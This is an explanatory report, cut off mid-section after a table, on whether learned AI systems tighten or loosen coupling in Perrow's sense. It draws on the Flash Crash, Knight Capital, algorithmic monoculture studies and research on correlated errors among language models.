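# Do Learned AI Systems Tighten or Loosen Coupling? Speed, Shared Models and Adaptability

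## What tight coupling means

In the study of accidents, coupling is the degree to which events in one part of a system directly affect the other parts. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot be delayed, reordered or done another way, so a failure in one part spreads quickly to the rest. When a system is loosely coupled, people can use delays, spare resources and alternative methods to contain a failure. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, made the distinction central to the study of industrial disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999), which covers nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and aircraft. Researchers still cite him when they write about artificial intelligence; *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), for example, draws on his work to consider what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters.

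This report is about learned AI systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Many of the newer ones are built on a foundation model, a term that Bommasani and colleagues (2021) chose in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a large model, trained on broad data, that many organisations use or adapt for many tasks. Organisations share such models partly because the models need so many resources that developers must reuse them repeatedly to recover the cost (*Picking on the Same Person*, 2022).

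Researchers disagree about whether learned systems make failures spread more easily in markets, firms and services. Machines act faster than people, so an error can do its damage before anyone notices. The usual example is the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Firms that share a model can also share its faults. On the other hand, a model that handles many tasks can take over from an absent worker or a broken piece of software, which is typical of loose coupling. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) finds both significant benefits and new risks when AI agents (systems that pursue a goal on their own) interact. Part of the disagreement arises because not everyone uses the word "coupling" as Perrow did.

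### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. Four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

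Perrow derived two dimensions from this case and others, interactive complexity and coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not expect and cannot readily see. Its opposite is linearity, as on an assembly line, where a stoppage in the middle has predictable effects at the far end. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) explains that complexity makes failures interact and tight coupling makes them cascade. A system with both will eventually have an accident that no amount of care could have prevented. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, although they are rare. He did not count Bhopal or Chernobyl among them, because he thought better management would have avoided both.

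### The six marks

In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow listed six features of a tightly coupled system, each with a loosely coupled counterpart, but he gave no formula for coupling. He explains the features at more length in his book *Normal Accidents*.

The first mark of tight coupling is that processes cannot be delayed. Reactions in a chemical plant are almost instantaneous, so operators cannot pause them to think, whereas a letter in an in-tray can wait until Monday. The second is that steps must follow a fixed order. The third is that only one method will reach the goal. Perrow called this "unifinality" and contrasted it with systems that can reach the same result in many ways.

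A tightly coupled organisation also has little slack, meaning spare time, staff, supplies and capacity. A loosely coupled one can waste some of these without much harm.

The last two marks concern recovery. In a tightly coupled system, the only buffers (which keep a disturbance away from other parts) and redundancies (which duplicate a part) are those that designers built in beforehand, like the emergency coolant pumps of a nuclear plant. In a loosely coupled system, people can also improvise others when something goes wrong. The same applies to substitution, which means replacing a failed part, person, supplier or method with another that does the job. A tightly coupled system has few substitutes, and they must be planned in advance.

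Tight coupling is a matter of degree. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for core cooling. One soon failed, but the other ran for days. Perrow also did not think that loose coupling was enough to make a system safe. He warned that designers who sense that lucky recoveries give them some margin tend to leave out even quite obvious safety devices.

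Two of Perrow's examples show why he separated coupling from complexity. A dam is linear, because anyone can understand what has gone wrong with it, but it is tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate the failed component and its failure brings down others. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts interact in unexpected ways, yet a colleague can teach for an absent lecturer, another dean can stand in for the dean, the administration can delay or withdraw a bad decision, and students can take many courses in a different order. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) disputes that the two dimensions are independent, arguing that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity because a part with many tight links can disturb many others.

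Coupling can also change. Perrow's example is air traffic control, which was more tightly coupled until technology made it feasible to impose separation rules and narrow routes. The airspace now has sectors with limited, controlled handoffs between them, and aircraft fly far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. The example matters for the argument about AI because new technology loosened the coupling. This happened because engineers used the technology to keep aircraft apart, when they could have used it only to fit in more of them.

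### Three questions under one word

In what Perrow called "common-mode connections", several parts rely on one shared thing, so a single fault can disable them all. He listed these under complexity rather than among the six marks of tight coupling, though limited substitution appears in both lists. So people who argue that shared AI models tighten coupling are using the word in a wider sense than Perrow did.

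If ten bakeries buy bad flour from the same mill, all ten have bad bread on the same morning, but no bakery has caused another's problem. Tamanna and Uddin (2026) make a similar distinction in *What Is Under the Hood?*, a study of construction software. They successfully scanned 494 public code repositories and found known-vulnerable components in 395 of them. Two families of shared packages accounted for exposure in about 70% of those 395. They call this dependence "technical coupling", but add that it does not establish that failures travel from one application to another.

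Common modes and tight coupling often occur together. Perrow (2011), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, argued that building software as one integrated piece instead of separate modules creates more common modes, more complexity and tighter coupling. But he also asked why Microsoft's near-monopoly in operating systems had not led to far more damage, and answered that the operating system is only one layer, which users run behind millions of different configurations of networks, firewalls and antivirus software.

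*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) also widens the term, using coupling to mean the number and strength of an AI component's connections to other components. It scores time delay separately, along with how easily an operator can correct a fault, although delay is the first of Perrow's marks of tight coupling. An AI system that has few connections but acts in a millisecond would therefore rate as loose on the paper's coupling scale and tight on Perrow's first mark.

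It is clearer to ask three separate questions:

- Does a failure spread faster? The evidence here is about time: how long a fault takes to reach the next part, and how long people need to notice and stop it.
- Do parts fail together? This is about common-mode dependence, and the thing to measure is whether systems go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce.
- Can people replace failed parts? What counts is whether a substitute exists, whether it is ready, and whether it does the job.

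The answers can differ for the same system, and they also affect each other. A firm may keep a second supplier as an emergency substitute, but if both suppliers run the same foundation model, a fault in that model could disable both at once. This is the main way a shared model tightens coupling even in Perrow's narrow sense.

### Where AI stood in 2023

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) made an early attempt to place AI on Perrow's chart in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They judged the AI of the time highly complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems piped models together. They expected coupling to tighten as algorithms began to interact directly, and marked current and future AI as separate points on the chart. Their example was a self-driving car with a language model that would have to connect to the brakes and steering. To keep coupling low, they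 suggested a confirmation screen before the system acts, which would put a delay and a person back into the process.

The observation about piping is now out of date. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes designers who arrange AI agents in teams, with manager agents and reviewer agents, inside the everyday workflows of human organisations. It is less certain whether this has borne out the prediction. In a chain of agents, one agent's mistake can become the next one's input, but a reviewer agent that stops bad work is a designed-in buffer.

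Giving "AI" a single place on the chart also has a more basic problem. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) objected that Perrow defined his key concepts vaguely and relied on examples, while engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, including coupling in time, control, data and structure. He also gave each industry one position, although designs within an industry vary. For instance, he put space missions among the tightly coupled systems, but spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the degree of coupling partly from how often accidents happened, which would make the theory circular.

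The objection is strong against ranking whole industries but weaker against applying the six marks to a particular design before anything has gone wrong, which is close to what Leveson and her co-authors recommended.

### An insurer replaces its clerks

An imaginary insurer has twenty clerks who each settle 50 claims a day, 1,000 in all, and a claim waits two days before a clerk reaches it. The company replaces the clerks with one learned model that decides and pays each claim as soon as it arrives.

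| Mark | Twenty clerks | One model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | Claims wait two days, and a manager can hold the pile | Money leaves at once | Tighter |
| Sequence | Clerks take urgent claims first and chase papers later | Fixed if the software demands each document in order; free if the model works with whatever has arrived | Either way |
| Methods | Clerks telephone, write or send an inspector | One automated route, though the model may accept photographs, letters or speech in many languages | Either way |
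| Slack | Some overtime, no more | No spare staff, but the company can rent more computing power | Looser for surges |
| Buffers | Clerks notice oddities and ask a colleague | Only the checks that the company builds in | Tighter |
| Substitution | Nineteen clerks cover for one who is ill | Nobody covers for the model unless the company has arranged it | Tighter |

Suppose that criminals file 3,000 false claims overnight, for £400 each. Under the old arrangement, the queue grows from 2,000 claims to 5,000, and the company has two days to find out why before it pays the first of them. The model may have paid out £1.2 million by morning. If instead a storm triples the number of genuine claims for five days, the clerks fall behind by 2,000 claims a day. The wait grows from two days to twelve, and the queue that helps protect the company from fraud also delays payments to customers who need a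 new roof. The model keeps up if it has enough computing power.

A single mistake can also affect more claims. A clerk who misreads an exclusion in the policy gets at most 50 claims a day wrong, while a model that makes the same mistake can get all 1,000 wrong.

Adding up the marks in the table and calling the new arrangement three parts tighter would make little sense, because each mark matters more for some failures than for others, and the company can change most of them. It could, for example, hold large payments for a day or keep four clerks practised in the work. The table also covers only what happens inside the company. If nine competitors install the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, the first insurer's six marks stay the same, but a customer it wrongly refuses may well be refused by the other nine too.

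## Machine speed and the loss of human slack

The imaginary insurer's queue gave its managers two days to stop a fraud, although nobody had designed it as a safeguard. The clerks were just slow. Much of the worry about AI and coupling is that slowness of this kind has long protected markets and firms, and that automation removes it. The argument has three premises:

1. Automated parts respond to each other faster than people can notice a fault and step in.
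2. When people did the work, their delays acted as buffers, because a fault had to wait for someone before it could go any further.
3. Organisations that automate the work do not replace those delays with anything as good.

If all three premises hold, failures spread further before anyone stops them, which is tighter coupling in Perrow's original sense. The argument depends on the third premise because engineers can build a delay into software.

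### The Flash Crash of 2010

Most of the evidence comes from financial markets, where the fastest trading programs react within microseconds. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, drew on 189 interviews with market participants, fieldwork at a trading firm and official documents. They concluded that automated markets are both complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Their main example is the crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets briefly lost $1 trillion in value.

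At 2:32 that afternoon, with prices already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of US shares. The fund had set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this account from the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

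This setting helped create a loop. Other programs treated the heavy selling as a sign that prices would fall further, so they sold as well. That raised the volume, which made the fund's algorithm sell faster. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell at very high speed) traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Nearly all of that trading passed contracts around without absorbing the fund's sale.

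The fall then spread to shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Meanwhile, computers at the New York Stock Exchange had fallen behind, and for several stocks the public price feed ran more than 20 seconds late on average, while the exchange's direct feed to trading firms ran about 0.008 seconds late. Many firms compare the two feeds to check their data. When the feeds differed, the firms' programs stopped trading, as designed, which removed more buyers from a market already short of them. Many orders went to Nasdaq, a rival exchange, instead of New York, and the surge overwhelmed Nasdaq's systems.

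By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini had regained nearly all its losses.

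CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back. It has an interest in saying so, and nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause. Min and Borch describe the halt as covering all trading, but according to the official account quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, it covered only the E-mini. Some shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

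The crash supports the first premise well. It fits the third less easily, because the delay that seems to have helped lasted only five seconds, and engineers had built it into the market beforehand.

The market was short of capital as well as time. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The combined net holdings of all the short-term intermediaries, fast and slow, never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so these firms had no room for the 75,000 the fund wanted to sell. A slower sale would have given longer-term investors a chance to arrive with more money, so the shortages of time and capital made each other worse.

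### How prudent firms can worsen a crash

Min and Borch conclude from these events that precautions that are sensible for each firm can make the whole market less stable. It is prudent for a firm to check its data and stop trading when the data looks wrong, or to use a stop-loss order, which sells a holding automatically once its price falls to a set level. But if every firm takes the same precaution at once, nobody is left to buy.

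Suppose ten firms hold a share priced at 100. Their stop-loss orders are set at 98, 96, 94 and so on down to 80, and each forced sale lowers the price by 2. If the price dips to 98, the first firm sells. That lowers the price to 96, so the second firm sells, and this continues until all ten have sold and the price is 78. None of the firms can foresee this, because stop-loss orders stay hidden until the market reaches their price. If a few minutes passed between sales, a bargain hunter might well buy at 96 and stop the fall.

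A firm that stops trading loosens its own tie to the market, but it also removes a buyer that other firms were counting on. The regulators thought that trading pauses over mismatched data did not play a dominant role in 2010, but Min and Borch cite later researchers who think they were critical.

One remedy would be to require market makers, the firms that exchanges reward for standing ready to buy and sell, to stay in the market when prices fall. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam excused them during extreme volatility. A stricter duty would cost these firms money on the worst days and conflict with their need to shut down a faulty system.

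### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update. A technician copied new code to seven of eight servers but missed the last. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched that function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the function once an order was complete, so the function kept sending orders to the market and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

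Knight's staff had plenty of time to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30, so this was not purely a case of machine speed. From 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the staff tried to repair the system while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the same fault there.

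Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked the limit to anything that could stop an order. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the whole event. The case is strong evidence for the third premise and weaker evidence for the second, since an hour and a half of slack did not help people who did not know anything was wrong. The failure also spread less than it might have. Knight's orders helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, giving some other traders worse prices and some better ones, but Knight itself suffered most of the damage, and a competitor soon bought it.

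### Automation or learning?

The evidence here concerns automation in general, since neither case involved much learning. The mutual fund's 9% rule was a setting that people chose, Knight's fault lay in ordinary code, and Min and Borch note that most trading algorithms still carried out instructions that people had written.

The argument from speed is strongest where a learned system replaces a person and weak where it replaces an older program, because learning does not in itself make software fast. A hand-written trading rule can act in microseconds, while a large language model may need several seconds to write a reply. Learned software may also react to a new situation in a way its developers did not expect, but that adds complexity rather than speed.

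Apart from simulated markets of language-model traders, the closest thing to a test is Tyler Capital, the London firm where Min and Borch did their fieldwork. Since 2014 it has relied entirely on machine learning, with software that works out trading strategies from data. The firm monitored its system through two undersea cables, which the network provider had laid far apart so that one could back up the other. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both. The system, which ran in a data centre in Illinois, kept trading. Staff could still watch it with a slower manual tool, but the head of trading judged this not safe enough and used the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders.

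Reaching that point took almost 30 minutes, at a firm that was more careful about such things than any other Min and Borch visited. Knight had ruined itself in 45 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because Tyler's trading was working normally and nobody had to hurry. For the same reason, the incident is evidence about how fast people act, but not much evidence about learned software.

A 2018 exercise is more informative on that point. Tyler hired a law firm to simulate a catastrophe in which the system's strategies combined to set off a market panic, and staff had to relax some of the system's controls to make the scenario possible. This suggests that fixed limits can contain a learned system, though Tyler itself commissioned the exercise.

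Faster software can also give people more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that the need to fight at machine speed could raise the risk of unintended escalation between nuclear powers. But they also think that automation, if used properly, could gain time for leaders in a crisis. Suppose leaders have 20 minutes to respond to a warning, and software cuts the analysis from 12 minutes to 2. They then have 18 minutes to think instead of 8. If the other side's software also cuts the 20 minutes to 10, they are back to 8. The time left to think therefore depends largely on whether AI shortens only the analysis or the deadline as well.

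### Patches, code and mammograms

AI tools are finding flaws in widely used programs, and organisations are racing to install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. In doing so they lose a form of slack, the time they would otherwise have spent testing each patch.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, reports that AI helped find sweeping flaws in PHP, a language that powers websites around the world. The urgent updates that followed caused some limited outages. On 17 November 2026, a network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems, including the agency's, unable to restart as expected. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance,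 which may have been the same work.

Banks gave a similar explanation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Former security officials have said more broadly that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

If Clayton is right, AI tightened the coupling of a network without running any part of it. But the evidence is thin, because it rests largely on one official's remark on the day, and other outages that month had different causes. Microsoft, for instance, traced its outage to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not responsible. Leaving the PHP flaws unpatched might also have led to worse failures than the patches did.

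*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence, and it points mostly the other way. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer by using AI. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, although the main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a factor of 1.46. The share of changes that undid earlier ones (reverts) did not rise.

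If speed alone let more faults through, there should be some sign of it in the reverts. The checking did change. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. So the company did replace the human delay, contrary to the third premise, but whether automated review is as good remains an open question. He and colleagues accept that reverts miss many defects and say they cannot rule out a loss of quality. A count of reverts would not have caught Knight's old function, for example, which sat unused for nine years before it did any harm.

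Human review has declined in software development too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in code from 224 organisations, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes by June 2026 as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure for changes made without AI was 46%, so the decline was not limited to AI-assisted code.

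AI-supported breast screening is a more encouraging case. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish randomised trial of it with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Earlier interim results showed that AI cut reading work by 44%, according to the medical news service ecancer (January 2026). If each mammogram used to get two human readings, it would now get little more than one on average.

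The first premise does not apply here, because one woman's mammogram does not affect another's, and a single misreading harms only one patient. The hours the software saves give the hospital slack if it keeps its radiologists. If it lets them go, it will have fewer people to call on when the software breaks down.

### Putting slack back by design

A month after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that a 10% price swing within five minutes would halt trading in a share for five minutes on every US market. Applying the rule everywhere was sensible, since halts at the New York exchange alone had not calmed the crash. The drawback is that people who need to sell during those five minutes cannot. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts and so cause the fall that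 the rule is meant to interrupt.

A confirmation step, like the screen that Bianchi and colleagues proposed, takes staff time. If someone at the imaginary insurer spent one minute on each of its 1,000 daily claims, the checks would take nearly 17 hours of work a day. The insurer could save most of that time by confirming only payments above £500, but then all 3,000 fraudulent £400 claims would go through. People who confirm things all day may also stop looking at what they approve. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled, and about half of all pull requests got human approval without a single comment.

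Utah is testing an AI prescribing system with physician review that decreases in stages. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

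This takes much more of physicians' time at first than it does later. After the 100th patient, though, physicians can catch a mistake only after it has reached the patient. The early stages are also too short to reliably reveal rare faults. An error that harms one patient in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients, and a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. Utah limits the possible harm by restricting the system to a short list of topical treatments, so patients who need a stronger drug still have to wait for a doctor.

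## Shared models and correlated errors

The software company that handed much of its code review to AI still had a second check on its programmers' work, but a second check is less useful if it misses the same faults as the first.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 10 faults in every 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they both miss the same 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%, or 64 faults. (The 0.09 is 0.1 × 0.9, the variance of something that happens one time in ten.) The second checker catches 90 of the 100 faults the first one misses if their errors are independent, but only 36 if they are correlated. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the difference, since each misses 10% in both cases.

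This is why common-mode dependence matters. Adding more checkers does not solve the problem. Suppose N models estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Each model's error has a part of its own and a part that all the models share. The models' own parts tend to cancel out when averaged, so the first term shrinks as N grows. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared part. With ρ = 0.6, averaging ten models lowers the variance from σ² to 0.64σ², and averaging a million would lower it only to about 0.6σ². Ten such models reduce the variance about as much as 1.6 independent ones would, and adding more models can't raise that figure above 1.7.

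### Two firms and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock. Warnings about algorithmic monoculture often compare it to farming, where one disease can wipe out a crop that every farmer grows. They suggest that a shared algorithm works well in normal times and fails badly after a shock.

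In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the firms' evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

For example, suppose there are three candidates and only one is any good. In the Mallows model, one of the standard models of noisy ranking that the paper uses, every pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If this factor is 0.5 for the firms' own evaluators and 0.45 for the algorithm, the evaluators put the good candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 61% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

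| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.9% chance, compared with 44.2% if both had kept their own evaluators.

This happens partly because the firms lose a second opinion. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the good candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas a firm with its own evaluator might notice what its rival missed. A more accurate algorithm also makes each firm a tougher competitor, which leaves a worse pool for the other. Neither firm considers this effect on the other when deciding whether to use the algorithm.

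Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in the Mallows model, no matter how good the firms' own evaluators are, some algorithm will have this effect. The algorithm must be only moderately better than the evaluators, because a much better one makes up for the lost second opinion. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. The losses in the paper's examples are small. One is about 4% of the total value of the hires, and another is a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm.

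The gap can be larger when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market where each firm's own algorithm scores every candidate with an independent error. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates find jobs approaches 100%, whereas a single imperfect algorithm shared by all firms keeps making the same mistakes. Separate algorithms have this advantage only if very large errors are rare, because otherwise the highest scores mostly reflect luck. Sharing does help successful applicants in this model, because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can choose the employer they like best.

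### How much sharing can cost

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm picks whatever ranking method suits it, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and algorithms. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the original paper.)

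The proof starts with the people the firms would hire under the best arrangement. If earlier firms have already taken at least half of these people's combined value by the time each firm's turn comes, the total value of all hires is at least half the best possible. Otherwise, more than half is still available, and firms could get it by switching methods. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

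The paper calls this result reassuring, but the guarantee is not very strong, since it allows half the value to be lost. The guarantee also rests on two assumptions. The first is that no hire has negative value to an employer. Kleinberg and Raghavan allowed for harmful hires, and found cases in which sharing turned a total gain into a loss. The second is that a ranking puts any two candidates in the right order at least as often as the wrong one, which may not be true if the ranking is biased. If a ranking can be twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right, the best arrangement could be up to five times as good as the one the firms choose. With unlimited bias, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

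Raghavan has since co-written a broader defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan reject the most common objection, that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. If 90 firms have one job each and 100 people apply, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Under a shared algorithm, the candidate ranked second for the first job may well get the next one. Sharing changes who misses out, but they see no general reason to expect it to disadvantage a particular social group more.

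This is a good reply where the number of places is fixed, as it roughly is in hiring and college admissions. It is weaker for insurance. Ten insurers that share a model and wrongly refuse a customer do not have to insure someone else instead, so the mistake can leave more people without cover.

Hedden and Raghavan partly accept a different objection, that a single algorithm uses less information than many separate ones. They also worry that it explores too little, because an algorithm that rejects good candidates may never receive the data that would correct it. They propose combining the separate algorithms into one. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which firms used a single shared estimate of each candidate, separate estimates, or the average of the separate estimates. The average did best, closely followed by the separate estimates, and the single estimate came last.

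They doubt that this is always practical, since someone would first have to collect every firm's judgement of every candidate. Averaging also cannot remove errors that the separate algorithms share, as the variance formula shows. The combined algorithm is still one system, so a software fault or an attack could affect every firm that uses it. The simulations measured hiring quality and did not include breakdowns.

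### Shared data and shared foundation models

In 2022, *Picking on the Same Person* introduced a measure of outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get the same result from different decision-makers. The measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A score of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. The two correlated checkers would score 6.4.

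The paper tested the effect of sharing training data by training models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each learned from a separate sample. Sharing the records generally raised the score but hardly changed the models' accuracy. The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed some of it.

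The results for foundation models were mixed. The researchers built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. To their surprise, systems that shared the foundation model CLIP overlapped less in their failures than systems trained from scratch. The researchers suggested that CLIP's much broader training had kept the systems from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. Retraining all of CLIP produced less overlap than leaving it unchanged and adding a simple classifier on top. The results are evidence that sharing a model can increase or reduce overlap in failures, but they are a weaker guide to the size of the effect today because these models are small and old by current standards.

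*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why models trained on the same data can share blind spots. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a certain group. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and every model trained on that sample then has to make predictions about its members without any examples of them. Training more models on the same sample does not help, because retraining on the same data can help only when the mistake comes from random choices made during training. A sample of 5,000 would reduce the chance of missing the group to under 1%.

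### Language models from different vendors

A cautious firm might buy a language model from one company and use another company's model to check it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this check is independent. The paper compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing.

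Models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those weaker than itself because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. A company that uses AI to review AI-written code could have the same problem.

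Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everybody. The figures also measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured joint failure directly by having nine language models judge 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

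*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a still higher correlation, 0.59, when small models made rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 estimates from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that choosing judges from different families did not consistently add diversity.

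Taking a majority vote among models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was not always the majority answer.

Firms may still do better to choose the most accurate models, even if those models make similar errors. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 models to score real CVs. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen its interviewees independently and at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were a poor fit for the job. When the simulation fixed the number of jobs, the firms hired best with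 the latest model from each AI company. These models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

### When systems need to differ

Agreement can be a problem even when nobody has made a mistake, as when many trading programs sell at once. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues studied this with a simple game in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some players could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to differ from it. People played with people and models with models. The table shows the share of pairs that gave the same answer.

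| Task | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

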